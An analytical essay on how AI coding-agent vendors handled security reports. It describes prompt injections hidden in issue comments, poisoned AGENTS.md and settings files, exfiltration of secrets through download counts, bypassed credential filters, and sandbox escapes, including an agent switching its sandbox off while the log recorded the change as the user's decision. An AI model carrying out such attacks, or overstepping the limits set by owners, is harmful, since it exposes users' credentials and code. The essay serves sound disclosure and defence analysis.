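GitHub first closed Guan's report as Informative, saying that the issue was known and not a significant risk, and that its staff couldn't reproduce it. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code, which contained a filter meant to keep credentials away from the commands the agent runs. GitHub reopened the report and paid him. Guan had bypassed that filter, as well as Copilot's scan for leaked secrets and its restrictions on network access. GitHub later called the flaw a known limitation of the design, which is more convincing than its first answer, because a company that builds three defences against credential theft presumably considers it a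 significant risk.

The Copilot attack needed a person to assign the issue to the agent, but that person saw only a harmless request because the attacker's instructions were in a comment that GitHub's page doesn't display. As in GhostApproval, the user approved something the product had only partly shown them.

### Gemini CLI: a score of 10 and a new default

On 5 August 2026, Elad Meged of the security firm Novee presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat security conference. He had tested each agent in its vendor's own repository with the default configuration. Witts (2026) concludes in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors therefore couldn't blame user misconfiguration. That is true of their customers, but a vendor's own engineers can also misconfigure a sound product.

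Google published an advisory on Gemini CLI on 24 April, which OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces in full. The advisory confirms two problems. In headless mode, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder and loaded settings from it, so a hostile pull request could include settings that ran the attacker's code. Novee's report, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), adds that this happened before the agent's sandbox started.

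Gemini CLI also ignored the owner's detailed list of permitted commands when it ran in the mode that approves every action automatically. An owner who had allowed one harmless command had in effect allowed every command. This weakens the argument from consent more than a missing dialog does, because the owner had made a careful decision that the software did not apply.

Google gave the advisory a score of 10.0, the maximum, and changed both behaviours. Gemini CLI now requires explicit trust in headless mode, as it does when a person is present, and it enforces the list of commands. The advisory credits Novee and Pillar Security. It does not credit Guan's group, although it appeared nine days after his post and covers a similar risk from issues opened by strangers.

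Google published CVE-2026-12537 two months later, on 24 June, again with a score of 10 (MITRE, *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows*, 2026). The CVE's description covers the hostile settings, but readers have to follow the link to the advisory to learn about the ignored list of commands. In the record, CISA says that attackers could automate the attack but that nobody was known to be exploiting it.

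INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) also lists a score of 7.8 under the older version of CVSS. A local attack that needs a user's help can produce that score, as can other combinations of inputs. Such an attack would fit the case of a developer opening a hostile project on a laptop, but not that of a pipeline that a stranger can start over the internet.

### Claude Code: three flaws and one CVE

Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub workflow, the second and third after Anthropic had patched the one before. Claude Code's 23 security checks treated part of one Git command as harmless text, but Git would run it as a program. Anthropic then took away the agent's ability to run commands, according to Witts, but Meged stole secrets through file-reading commands that Claude Code still approved automatically.

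His last route used Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Claude Code's web-fetching tool could visit any page there without the user's approval, including pages an attacker controlled. The site publishes download counts, so a manipulated agent could encode a secret in its choice of files to request, and the attacker could read it from the counts.

Anthropic's notice, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) reproduces, confirms this last flaw, credits Novee and gives 2.1.163 as the fixed version. It also says that the owner's restrictions on the agent's tools didn't apply to Hugging Face. As with Gemini CLI, the agent could ignore a limit the owner had set. Anthropic adds that a reliable attack requires untrusted content to reach the model, but a workflow that sorts issues filed by strangers meets this condition every time it runs.

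The other two flaws are less well documented publicly. The South Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports in *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명* that the Git flaw has neither a CVE nor a published fixed version, and that Novee's work on all three agents produced only two CVEs, one of them for Gemini CLI. Witts writes that the vendors have patched everything, but a team that pins Claude Code to an older version can look up only the Hugging Face flaw.

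송 reports that Anthropic scored that flaw 6.0 under CVSS 4.0, while NVD scored it 9.1 under version 3.1. GitLab lists 6.5, also under version 3.1, based on an attack that needs a user's action and affects only confidentiality. In a pipeline, the attacker can often start the agent by opening an issue, and removing the user's action would raise GitLab's score to 7.5. A flaw that only leaks data can score at most 8.6 under version 3.1, so the 9.1 must reflect some further damage. That would make sense if the leaked secret was a token that let the attacker change the project's code.

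Novee sells security testing, but Microsoft (2026) has also reported this kind of weakness. It said in June that Claude Code's GitHub workflow could expose secrets when it processed untrusted issues. Microsoft has a competing agent through GitHub, which it owns, but Anthropic's own notice supports the general finding.

### Codex: the sandbox worked, but the workflow changed

OpenAI's repository ran Codex twice in one job, on the same copy of the project. Text from a stranger could lead the first run to write an instruction file called AGENTS.md. The second run, which had more privileges, would then load that file as instructions.

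By Novee's account, which 송 reports, OpenAI's position was that the sandbox had behaved exactly as documented. There is no CVE and no fixed version of Codex to install, and OpenAI has no advisory against which to check Novee's summary. Still, OpenAI did change several things:

- It split the two runs into separate jobs.
- It now runs Codex there with a read-only sandbox and without administrator rights.
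- Its guidance now tells users to treat instruction files in a repository as untrusted input.
- The guidance also recommends making Codex the last step of a job.

OpenAI's position on the sandbox is reasonable, because Codex's documentation allows the agent to write inside the workspace, and AGENTS.md was there. The mistake was giving a more powerful run a folder that a less trustworthy run had just edited. OpenAI made that mistake as the owner of a repository and, by its own account, not as the maker of Codex.

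But few customers are likely to understand Codex better than OpenAI's own engineers. If those engineers overlooked the danger, other workflow owners probably will too. Underhill (2026) warns in *Black Hat 2026* that organisations with similar multi-stage workflows may still be vulnerable. OpenAI could have made Codex ignore, by default, any instruction file that has changed since the job began. This would have protected other people's workflows, though it might have broken some that change the file on purpose.

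### Who should fix an unsafe default?

Only the repository's owner knows which credentials the job needs and which contributors to trust. Guan suggests giving an agent no more access than a new employee would need for the same task. For example, an agent that summarises issues doesn't need a token that can change code.

Claude Code has a setting that lets people without write access start a workflow. The documentation marked it "RISKY" and said to use it only with very limited permissions, such as those for labelling issues. Anthropic's own example workflow for sorting new issues shows why this advice isn't enough. It turned the setting on for everyone, with permissions close to those the documentation recommended.

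RyotaK found that even this was unsafe. The agent published a summary of each job, which an attacker could use to obtain a token for editing issues. The attacker could then alter an issue written by a trusted person, and a more powerful workflow would treat the altered text as that person's. An owner who followed both the example and the warning would have been exposed, and many repositories had copied the example. On 17 February, a month after RyotaK reported the problem to Anthropic, attackers exploited a similar mistake in the workflows of Cline, another coding agent.

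The pipeline's host can protect all its users at once. GitHub's default for pull requests from forks helps protect repositories regardless of which agent the owner has installed or whether the owner has heard of prompt injection. Extending that default to issues would be harder. A conventional program that labels issues doesn't follow instructions in their text, but it needs a token to apply the labels, so withholding all credentials would break many harmless jobs. GitHub also can't always tell from a workflow file whether a step uses a language model. For Copilot, GitHub is both the host and the maker, so it can't refer the problem to another company.

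That leaves the agent's maker mainly responsible for the default. The maker decides what the agent trusts when the owner hasn't said anything, and usually writes the example that owners copy. Meged told his audience, "you inherit every assumption that the developer made for you". An owner who gives a labelling agent unnecessary power to rewrite the project is responsible for that choice, provided the agent enforces the limits the owner did set. Gemini CLI and Claude Code both failed to enforce such limits.

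### Changing the default or documenting the risk

Changing a default can disrupt existing workflows. Google warned in its April advisory that workflows relying on automatic trust would stop loading the project's settings, and that some relying on the unenforced command list might "fail silently". A silent failure can also be dangerous, because if a workflow that checks every pull request for security problems stops doing so without an error, the owner may assume that the code is fine.

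Google's remedy also depends on the owner more than its new default suggests. Google tells owners whose workflows handle only trusted input to add a setting that declares the folder trusted. It tells those who handle untrusted input to follow its hardening guidance first, then add the same setting. Someone hurrying to repair a broken pipeline could add the setting without reading the guidance, which would restore the old automatic trust. They would still have chosen to trust the folder, whereas Gemini CLI previously trusted it without telling them.

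Anthropic responded to RyotaK's reports with smaller changes. It stopped automated accounts from starting the workflow by default, turned off the public summary, and made the agent ignore issues edited after the workflow began. It also decided to remove secrets from the environment of programs that Claude Code starts. This helps, but Guan and Meged got around similar filters in Copilot and Gemini CLI, because the agent's main process still held the secrets and the programs it started could read them there.

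Documenting a risk doesn't break anyone's workflow, and it is the only option when the danger depends on how an owner combines several steps. But a warning protects only the owners who read it, and only if the vendor has judged the risk correctly. Anthropic had underestimated how much an attacker could do with permission to edit issues, so its warning led careful owners towards an unsafe setup.

A new default also protects far more people than new guidance does. Google's GitHub workflow runs the latest Gemini CLI unless the owner has pinned a version, so most users got the protection without doing anything. OpenAI's changes to its own workflow protect only OpenAI's repository, and everyone else has to find the new guidance and apply it.

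Many repository owners may need to fix their workflows. Aikido reported that real workflows were already open to this kind of attack, and RyotaK advises owners to check theirs for the setting that Anthropic's example turned on. An attack on an exposed workflow may still fail, since the project may have no valuable credentials or may already run a patched agent. But workflow files in public repositories are public, so attackers can search them for risky configurations. GitHub could do the same search and warn the owners.

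## Why do vendors answer the same flaw differently?

Underhill reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released mitigations for the attacks Novee presented at Black Hat. The three agents had failed in different ways, though, so flaws that several products share are a better way to compare vendors. If one team reports the same flaw to several vendors within a few months, differences in their responses probably come from the vendors, their products or luck.

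### Plugin4Shell: one missing check in four agents

Coding agents can install plugins (add-ons that supply extra tools and instructions) from online catalogues called marketplaces. A plugin runs with the agent's permissions, so a marketplace's operators may want to stop authors from changing plugins after a review. They can do this by pinning each plugin to one exact version, which Git identifies by a 40-character code.

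*Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026 by AIR, a young security company, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked which version they got. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make Git supply different code, and the agent would treat it as the reviewed version.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything when it happens. But the attacker must first control a repository behind a plugin the victim uses, for example by stealing the maintainer's account. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as one line that compares the installed version with the pin and stops if they differ.

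AIR told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Response | What the vendor's pages said |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Nine release notes, none about the pin |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on 12 August | "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
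| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No changelog entry about such a check |
| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch | Google had moved consumer users to another tool in June |

Nobody had assigned a CVE, and none of the vendors had published an advisory. Anthropic was the fastest, at 16 days or less, but OpenAI was the only one to tell users what it had changed.

Google's reason is that it is retiring Gemini CLI. This is a sensible use of engineers' time, but people who still have the program installed are left with the flaw, and without a CVE their scanners have no entry to match it against.

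GitHub's inaction is harder to explain, because its documentation describes a pinned install as immune to this kind of change. GitHub also added pinning to Copilot CLI in a pre-release, apparently in the summer of 2026, without mentioning a check. It may not have acted because its own hosting service rejects the names that the attack on Copilot relies on. AIR concedes that a marketplace could block this version of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub. GitHub's engineers may therefore have seen the flaw as a problem with other companies' hosts, although Copilot officially supports those hosts too.

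### Planted programs and writable settings

Cymulate, which sells simulated attacks for testing defences, provides two more comparisons. The first concerns flaws involving planted programs, like the one Mindgard found in Cursor on Windows. Besides the report that Cursor closed as Informative, Kalendarov and colleagues reported such flaws in three other products.

GitHub accepted the report about Copilot CLI and paid a bounty. It then lowered the severity to low, wrote that "the behavior may not be changed immediately", and closed the report as resolved. GitHub doesn't disclose low-severity reports, so its users got no notice. But the planted program ran before Copilot CLI asked whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic had published a CVE for the same flaw in Claude Code, involving Yarn.

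OpenAI closed the report about its Codex desktop app as Not Applicable on 10 March. It argued that an attacker who could replace git.exe remotely would already have access to the machine. That argument doesn't address the reported attack, in which the hostile file arrives inside a project the developer downloads and the developer's own copy of Git isn't replaced. The researchers explained this, and OpenAI reviewed their reply but kept its decision.

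Google received the report about Gemini CLI in early January and recognised the flaw as valid after a long exchange. By early June it had neither released a patch nor given a date for one.

Amazon handled a different flaw better. Its code editor, Kiro, let the agent change a settings file without asking the user, and then ran a command from that file the next time the user opened the project. Amazon fixed this in version 0.11 by requiring approval. In June, after Cymulate published its article, Amazon issued a security bulletin and a CVE with a score of 8.8. Cymulate still writes in the article's introduction that GitHub was the only vendor to properly validate a report, so Amazon's full response evidently came late.

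The Kiro flaw is similar to three that the same team had published in April. In *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber showed that an agent inside a sandbox could write settings that would run commands outside the sandbox the next time the tool started. Claude Code protected one of its settings files only if the file already existed, and by default it didn't. Codex had almost the same gap, because the agent could create the settings folder if the project had none. Gemini CLI gave its sandbox write access to the user's main settings folder.

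Anthropic looked at its report within a day, shipped a fix 16 days after receiving it, and later paid a bounty and issued a CVE. OpenAI closed the Codex report as informational after eight days, saying that prompt injection was out of scope and that changing the settings required the user's approval. The researchers replied that Codex asked for no approval when the folder didn't exist yet, and that their video showed this, but OpenAI never answered. Google had acknowledged its report but made no decision after 90 days, the time its Project Zero team normally gives other companies to fix a flaw.

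The Claude Code and Codex reports are the most closely matched of those compared here. The same people reported nearly the same mistake six weeks apart, and both attacks could begin with a prompt injection. OpenAI treated the prompt injection as a reason to close the report and Anthropic did not, so the different outcomes probably reflect the companies' rules more than differences between the flaws.

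### The outcomes side by side

The table below adds the results of GhostApproval and SymJack. Each cell shows the vendor's last reported answer, and a dash means the researchers reported no test or result for that vendor.

| Vendor | Writable settings | Planted program | GhostApproval | SymJack | Plugin4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fixed, with a CVE | – | Rejected | Rejected; some warnings added | Fixed |
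| OpenAI | Closed as informational | Closed as not applicable | – | Closed as a false positive | Fixed |
| Google | No decision after 90 days | Accepted; no date | Fixed | Rejected | Will not fix |
| Cursor | – | Editor: fixed after about seven months; command-line agent: closed as Informative | Fixed, with a CVE | Closed as a duplicate | – |
| GitHub | – | Accepted as low severity; no promise to fix | – | No reply | No fix reported |
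| Amazon | Fixed, with a CVE | – | Fixed, with a CVE | – | – |

There are 25 cases in total, including Cognition and Augment, which didn't fix GhostApproval, and xAI, which hadn't replied about SymJack. Vendors fixed the flaw in eight cases, not counting the warnings that Anthropic added to Claude Code.

Amazon has the best record, but only two cases. GitHub fixed none of its three. OpenAI rejected every report in which the attack began inside the user's project, then fixed the flaw in which a plugin's version didn't match the pinned version.

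Google's only fix in the table was for Antigravity, and at least three of its four unfixed cases concern Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI's retirement explains the last of them but not the earlier ones, because Google fixed a different flaw in the tool in April, while the sandbox report was waiting for a decision.

The type of flaw matters at least as much as the vendor. No vendor accepted the SymJack report, in which the prompt repeated a command accurately but the command had a hidden effect. Half of the vendors fixed GhostApproval and half fixed Plugin4Shell. In both cases, the product had shown the user specific, false information about a file or a version. Only one of five products received a fix for planted programs, around the time Mindgard published.

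### What does a vendor gain by fixing a flaw?

Economists studied vendors' patching decisions long before coding agents existed. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model a vendor that weighs the cost of a fast fix against the losses it suffers while the flaw remains. In simplified form, the vendor chooses the time *t* that minimises

C(*t*) + λ × L(*t*)

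C is the cost of producing a fix by a given time, which falls if the engineers can take longer. L is what users lose until the fix arrives, and λ is the share of those losses that the vendor bears, for example through lost customers. The best time for society is the one that minimises C + L. Because λ is normally less than 1, the vendor tends to fix the flaw later than that.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which users lose $100,000 a week and the vendor bears a quarter of that.

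| | Fix in two weeks | Fix in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of producing the fix | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Users' losses | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Total cost to society | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost to the vendor | $250,000 | $200,000 |

The vendor saves $50,000 by waiting, at an extra cost to society of $100,000.

Now suppose a researcher publishes the flaw on the first day, and attackers triple the weekly losses. A fix in two weeks would cost the vendor $350,000 and a fix in four weeks would cost it $400,000, so it fixes the flaw in two. But users lose $600,000 in those two weeks, more than they would have lost in four weeks if the flaw had stayed unpublished. A deadline works better in this example. If the researcher promises to publish after two weeks, fixing the flaw by then would cost the vendor $250,000, while waiting until week four would cost it $300,000. The vendor therefore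 meets the deadline, and users lose only $200,000.

The data support part of this. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) used records of vulnerabilities from the early 2000s. At any given moment, a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one once the flaw was public. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors responded faster than others. The figures are old and cover conventional software, but Amazon's June bulletin and Cursor's git.exe fix are at least consistent with them.

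The work and disruption a fix involves explain less of the difference than one might expect. A one-line check takes little work, even with testing and release, and would reject hardly any legitimate plugins. Yet one of the three vendors still supporting their products hadn't shipped it by late September. The remedy for planted programs is also well known, but four out of five products lacked it when researchers last reported on them.

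Vendors may be more reluctant to fix a flaw when the fix takes something away from users. Kiro now interrupts users before its agent changes certain files, which some will find annoying. Vendors may also have rejected the SymJack reports because they feared a burdensome fix, although Anthropic's later warnings show that a partial fix was practical.

The other half of the model, the vendor's share of the losses, is hard to observe. When an attacker steals a developer's cloud credentials, most of the harm falls on the developer's employer. Amazon also sells the cloud accounts that a thief might enter, but that may not be why it took the Kiro flaw seriously. Google sells cloud services too, and after 90 days it still hadn't decided what to do about the Gemini CLI sandbox, which exposed a sign-in token with broad access to the user's Google Cloud account.

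Telang and Wattal (2007) found that a vendor's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when someone announced a flaw in its product, and by more if no patch was ready. One flaw in a coding agent probably has no visible effect on the share price of a company the size of Google or Microsoft. Anthropic and Cursor depend far more on their agents, which might give them a stronger reason to respond, but each also rejected several of these reports.

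### DeepSeek's three-day fix

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released an open-source coding agent called DeepSeek Harness in August 2026. OX Security's *CVE-2026-82533* describes a flaw in the agent's sandbox, with a severity score of 9.4. The sandbox limited where the agent's commands could write, but the agent could reach the program's controls and switch the sandbox off. The log then recorded the change as the user's decision.

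OX confirmed the flaw on 24 August and reported it to VulnCheck, the company that assigned the CVE. DeepSeek released a fix on 27 August, OX tested it on 30 August, and the CVE appeared on 8 September. OX doesn't say when DeepSeek learned of the flaw, so DeepSeek may have had more or less than three days to fix it.

The attack depended on hostile text getting the agent to run a command, the kind of precondition OpenAI cited when it closed the Codex report. Another company fixed one such flaw in three days, which suggests that these reports are specific enough to act on.

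DeepSeek could change its product more easily because it was only weeks old, still carried an alpha version number, and had few established workflows that a change might break. The product is also open source, so developers can inspect the code and judge the fix for themselves, which may put pressure on the company. The 2010 study found that open-source vendors patched faster. But openness alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's response, because Codex and Gemini CLI are open source too.

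### Do written rules or experience explain the answers?

Vendors rejected some reports under written rules that exclude certain kinds of flaws. Anthropic's triager cited an exclusion for symbolic links in the SymJack case, and OpenAI cited its exclusion of prompt injection in the settings case. Plugin4Shell involved neither symbolic links in a project nor text that misleads a model, so neither exclusion applied, and both companies fixed it.

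But attacks that use planted programs don't require misleading the model either, and OpenAI rejected the report of one with an argument about access to the machine. Google gave different answers to GhostApproval and SymJack, although both began with a link in a hostile project. Vendors write their own scope rules, so citing those rules doesn't explain why they excluded these attacks.

A vendor's experience explains very little of the difference. Google and Microsoft, GitHub's owner, have some of the oldest and largest security teams in the industry, whereas DeepSeek Harness had existed for only a few weeks. Several Microsoft engineers reviewed the Copilot CLI report before it went to GitHub's bounty programme, so one reader's inexperience doesn't explain the low rating.

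Whether a product has engineers with time to repair it may matter more. A large security team can confirm a flaw, but the product team usually has to write the fix. Google accepted the planted-program report without setting a date, and it looks as if its security team agreed with the report while its product team had other priorities. GitHub's answer gives the same impression. Outsiders can't check this without seeing how the companies assign the work.

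### How much can be blamed on overloaded triage?

The people who sort reports have a difficult job, and AI has made it harder in two ways.

One reason vendors answer the same flaw differently is that attacks on models don't always work. Google wrote in 2024 that its staff sometimes couldn't tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the attack only succeeded "about once every hundred times". If an attack works once in a hundred attempts, a triager who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it work.

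The number of bad reports also affects how vendors respond. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used open-source project curl, closed its bug bounty at the end of January 2026. He wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that fewer than 5% of reports in 2025 were real, down from more than 15% in earlier years, and he blamed AI-written reports for much of the change. Google's programme received over 140 reports about its generative AI products in its first year, fewer than three a week. About one in six led to a change, similar to the rate for Google's other products.

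A tired triager who expects 19 reports in 20 to be worthless will sometimes reject a good one. This could explain why OpenAI's programme answered a report about planted files as if it were about replacing an installed program. AI also helps people find real flaws, which adds to triagers' work because each of those reports deserves careful attention.

Still, overload explains a vendor's first answer better than its last. Attacks that use planted programs or unverified pins don't depend on how the model responds, so triagers could reproduce them every time. None of the rejections in the table rested mainly on a failure to reproduce the attack. The researchers also sent rebuttals about Codex and Cursor, and a vendor that reads a rebuttal and keeps its decision has had a second chance to notice a mistake. If no one read the rebuttal, overload remains a good explanation.

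### Competition among vendors

Kalendarov and colleagues blame the rush to release AI tools. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) give a reason for such a rush in *Sell First, Fix Later*. A vendor can send a patch to a million customers for about the same cost as to a thousand, so in a large market it has an incentive to release a buggier product early and spend more on fixing it later.

DeepSeek Harness fits the pattern of selling first and fixing later quite well, since it had a flaw and its vendor fixed it quickly. Competition explains why agents have so many flaws better than it explains why vendors refuse to fix them, because a company that plans to fix flaws later still has to fix them.

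Competition can speed up repairs. In *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (2010), Arora, Forman, Nandkumar and colleagues found that vendors patched faster when their rivals had the same flaw. A customer can switch after learning that one product is safe and another isn't.

Customers can ask a vendor why it lacks a fix only if they know that another vendor has one. Anthropic fixed Plugin4Shell in June, but its release notes didn't mention the fix, so for three months customers couldn't ask GitHub why Copilot lacked it. An announcement in June would also have alerted attackers to three unpatched products. That was a good reason for Anthropic to keep quiet at first, but it no longer applied after AIR published in September.

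### Fear of admitting a whole class of flaws

A vendor may reject a report mainly to avoid taking responsibility for every similar flaw. If Cursor agrees that a hostile file in a project is its responsibility, researchers can report every other way such a file might do harm. Each report could then require a fix, a payment and perhaps a public notice.

This explanation fits much of the table. Fixing Plugin4Shell requires one comparison between two codes and commits the vendor to nothing else, and two vendors fixed it within about two months. Accepting the SymJack report could commit a vendor to explaining the consequences of commands, and no vendor accepted it. Planted programs raise the broad question of who is responsible for a project's contents, which Cursor had already addressed with its shared-responsibility model.

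The settings flaws don't fit this theory well. Accepting them also implies a broad duty to protect every file that controls the agent, and Anthropic and Amazon took on that duty without apparent difficulty. Cursor fixed a similar settings flaw that Pillar reported. Fear of a broad category may therefore make refusal more likely, but it doesn't always lead to it.

No vendor has said that it rejects reports for this reason, and a reasonable engineer might reject the same reports on the merits, because flaws that raise broad questions are often ones where responsibility is unclear. If a vendor quietly changed its code after rejecting a report, that would suggest it was worried about the wider category of flaws, since a company that sincerely considers the behaviour harmless has no reason to change it. Anthropic's warnings after SymJack are slight evidence of such worry, but the company could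 also have wanted clearer prompts for other reasons.

### What the researchers gain

Companies that sell related products reported almost all the outcomes in the table. Cymulate uses its articles to advertise attack simulations for the flaws they describe, and advises companies to remove agents whose vendors won't fix them. AIR writes that customers of its marketplace and filtering products were safe from Plugin4Shell. It also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, although it describes its earlier research on hijacked add-ons, which most people would also call a supply-chain problem, in the same text.

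These interests probably affect the wording of the reports more than the test results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon shipped fixes that confirm the central claims about their own products. The interests could distort accounts of rejected reports more, because the public often learns a vendor's reasons only from the person whose report it rejected. Cymulate quotes only a few words from GitHub and paraphrases OpenAI, and either vendor's full reply might sound more sensible.

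Google owns Wiz, whose GhostApproval is the only report in the table from a Google company and the only one that led to a fix by Google. The connection might have helped Wiz reach the right engineers, or led it to write more favorably about Google. But ITPro reports that Amazon and Cursor also rated the flaw critical or high, so Google's response was consistent with theirs. Google has also fixed flaws that Pillar and Novee reported, and it owns neither company.

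### Cases that nobody wrote up

Researchers may publish a short note or nothing when a vendor answers politely and fixes the flaw quickly. They write longer and angrier articles when a vendor rejects the report or behaves much worse than other vendors. The table therefore almost certainly exaggerates how often vendors refuse, and eight fixes in 25 cases is not an estimate of the usual rate.

Fort, in *AISLE Discovers a One-Click RCE Vulnerability in Cursor, VS Code, and Google*, describes a flaw in three code editors in which a malicious link in a project's history could run commands if the user clicked it. The vendors fixed it in all three, although vendors have rejected other reports because the victim had to do something first. Fort's company sells the AI tool that found the flaw, so it had a reason to publish an account that blamed no one.

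A broader effort called IDEsaster found over 30 flaws in more than 10 AI development tools, and BeyondMachines reports that they led to 24 CVEs. If each CVE covered a different flaw, vendors or other organisations formally recognised up to four-fifths of the flaws. In the 2025 list by Lee and colleagues, a much smaller share had been fixed, but most of the reports had no recorded outcome yet.

Some rejections are missing as well. GitHub doesn't disclose low-severity reports, and a researcher who wants to stay on good terms with a bounty programme may accept a refusal and move on. Nobody knows whether these unpublished refusals outnumber the silent fixes. A researcher could get a fairer sample by publicly listing every report when sending it, with the vendor's name but no technical details, and later adding the outcome, whatever it was.

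## What can a researcher do when the vendor says no?

Suppose Tern's maker had closed Noor's report as Informative. She could appeal, write to the company's security team, involve an outside coordinator or broker, or publish. Each step puts more pressure on the vendor but leaves Noor with less control over what happens next. Some may break rules she accepted when she submitted the report, so she should read those rules before sending anything.

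### Appeals and direct contact

An appeal takes little effort and works best when the triager got a fact wrong. GitHub reopened Aonan Guan's report after he sent evidence from Copilot's code. Appeals work less well when the refusal rests on a policy. OpenAI, for example, reviewed a rebuttal about planted programs in Codex and kept its decision. An unsuccessful appeal may still produce a better explanation. OpenAI's 2024 bounty rules promised "a detailed explanation" to researchers whose reports it downgraded.

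Researchers can also try OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, which accepts some reports that "don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". OpenAI staff can move reports between this programme and the security one. An injection that hijacks Codex could qualify as a safety report after being rejected as a security report, but only if it works at least half the time.

Cato got Cursor to reopen its reports by writing directly to the security team, but writing directly didn't get Mindgard a prompt fix. The wording of such a message can break a vendor's rules. Anthropic forbids researchers to demand payment as a condition of disclosure, or to threaten to disclose a flaw "in an irresponsible manner". Giving the vendor a planned publication date doesn't obviously break this rule, but offering to drop the date in return for a reward would.

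### Coordinators and brokers

CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, contacts vendors on a researcher's behalf. It is most useful when a vendor doesn't answer or when several products share a flaw, as in GhostApproval. It can't force a vendor to write a patch. By default it publishes the flaw after 45 days, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), so it may not suit a researcher who wants more time.

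A broker has more leverage. HackerOne and Bugcrowd work for vendors, but the Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers and then reports them to the vendors, as TechTarget explains, so a vendor's reward rules barely constrain it. The Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* gives a vendor 120 days to act. If the vendor won't patch, the broker offers to work with the vendor on a public notice with workarounds. The broker promises never to keep a flaw quiet because a vendor doesn't want to address it, and it plans to publish a summary of the correspondence.

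Noor would lose control of the timing if she sold the flaw. A broker may also pay less for a flaw that the vendor has already seen and rejected. TrendAI, which runs the programme, may send protective filters to its own customers on the day it notifies the vendor. Those customers could be protected months before anyone else knows about the flaw, which would also help TrendAI's sales.

### Confidentiality terms and safe harbour

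Most bug bounty programmes let the vendor decide whether details of a flaw ever become public. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* says the main problem with this arrangement is that users may never learn about a flaw if the vendor ignores the report or decides not to fix the flaw.

Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them not to disclose even the existence of a vulnerability to the public or a third party until they have its written confirmation. CERT/CC and the Zero Day Initiative are third parties, so read literally, the rule would require Noor to get Anthropic's permission before asking either for help. The rule doesn't cover cases where Anthropic decides there is no vulnerability. Its argument for secrecy is weak in those cases, and both Wiz and Adversa AI published flaws that Anthropic had rejected.

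OpenAI asks researchers to stay silent about a flaw "while we are working on a fix". If it declines to fix the flaw, that request no longer seems to apply.

Safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Anthropic offers it to people who "in our sole determination" made a good-faith effort to comply. So the company that rejected a report also decides whether its author is protected, which could make a cautious researcher hesitate to publish.

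A vendor also can't make promises for other companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that third parties run. OpenAI's safety programme requires tests involving MCP to comply with third parties' terms, according to SecurityBrief UK. This gap is serious for research on agents because an injection often travels through someone else's service, such as a project tracker or a code-hosting site.

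It is less clear whether safe harbour covers research on the model itself. Anthropic asks people to email jailbreaks and similar findings to a separate address, and its safe harbour covers research that follows the bounty policy. A researcher can't be sure in advance that this includes an injection experiment that Anthropic later classes as model behaviour. HackerOne's May 2026 copy of the rules has a separate field for an AI safe harbour, but it is empty, which may be an oversight. A researcher who attacks an agent on their own laptop, using their own files, probably takes much less risk than one who tests a vendor's servers.

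### ZDI-26-305: a Codex flaw published without a patch

The Zero Day Initiative followed its policy on refusals when OpenAI rejected its report about the Codex sandbox. The Zero Day Initiative published this record of the exchange with its advisory, ZDI-26-305:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | The Zero Day Initiative reports the flaw |
| 25 February | OpenAI acknowledges the report |
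| 5 March | OpenAI asks for technical clarification |
| 9 March | The Zero Day Initiative sends more details |
| 6 April | OpenAI says it has reproduced the behaviour |
| 13 April | OpenAI rejects the report as out of scope for its bug bounty. The Zero Day Initiative replies that it doesn't accept bounties and asks for a fix date. OpenAI answers that the flaw is not in the default Codex product surface |
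| 17 April | The Zero Day Initiative tells OpenAI that it intends to publish |
| 28 April | The Zero Day Initiative publishes the advisory |

The process took 63 days. vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-29475* (2026), which tracks upcoming advisories, listed a severity score of 8.6 and a deadline of 24 June, so the Zero Day Initiative published eight weeks early. Publishing early is defensible because the 120 days are meant to give the vendor time to prepare a fix, and OpenAI had given no sign that it was preparing one.

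The Zero Day Initiative's advisory could have been more useful to Codex users. It placed the flaw in "the JavaScript execution environment" and said the only real mitigation was to restrict interaction with the product. *The Codex CLI JavaScript REPL* (2026) describes an experimental JavaScript environment that Codex had at the time, which users had to turn on themselves. If the flaw was in that component, OpenAI's remark about the default product was accurate, and users could have protected themselves by leaving the feature off. This is a guess, because neither company publicly linked the flaw to that feature.

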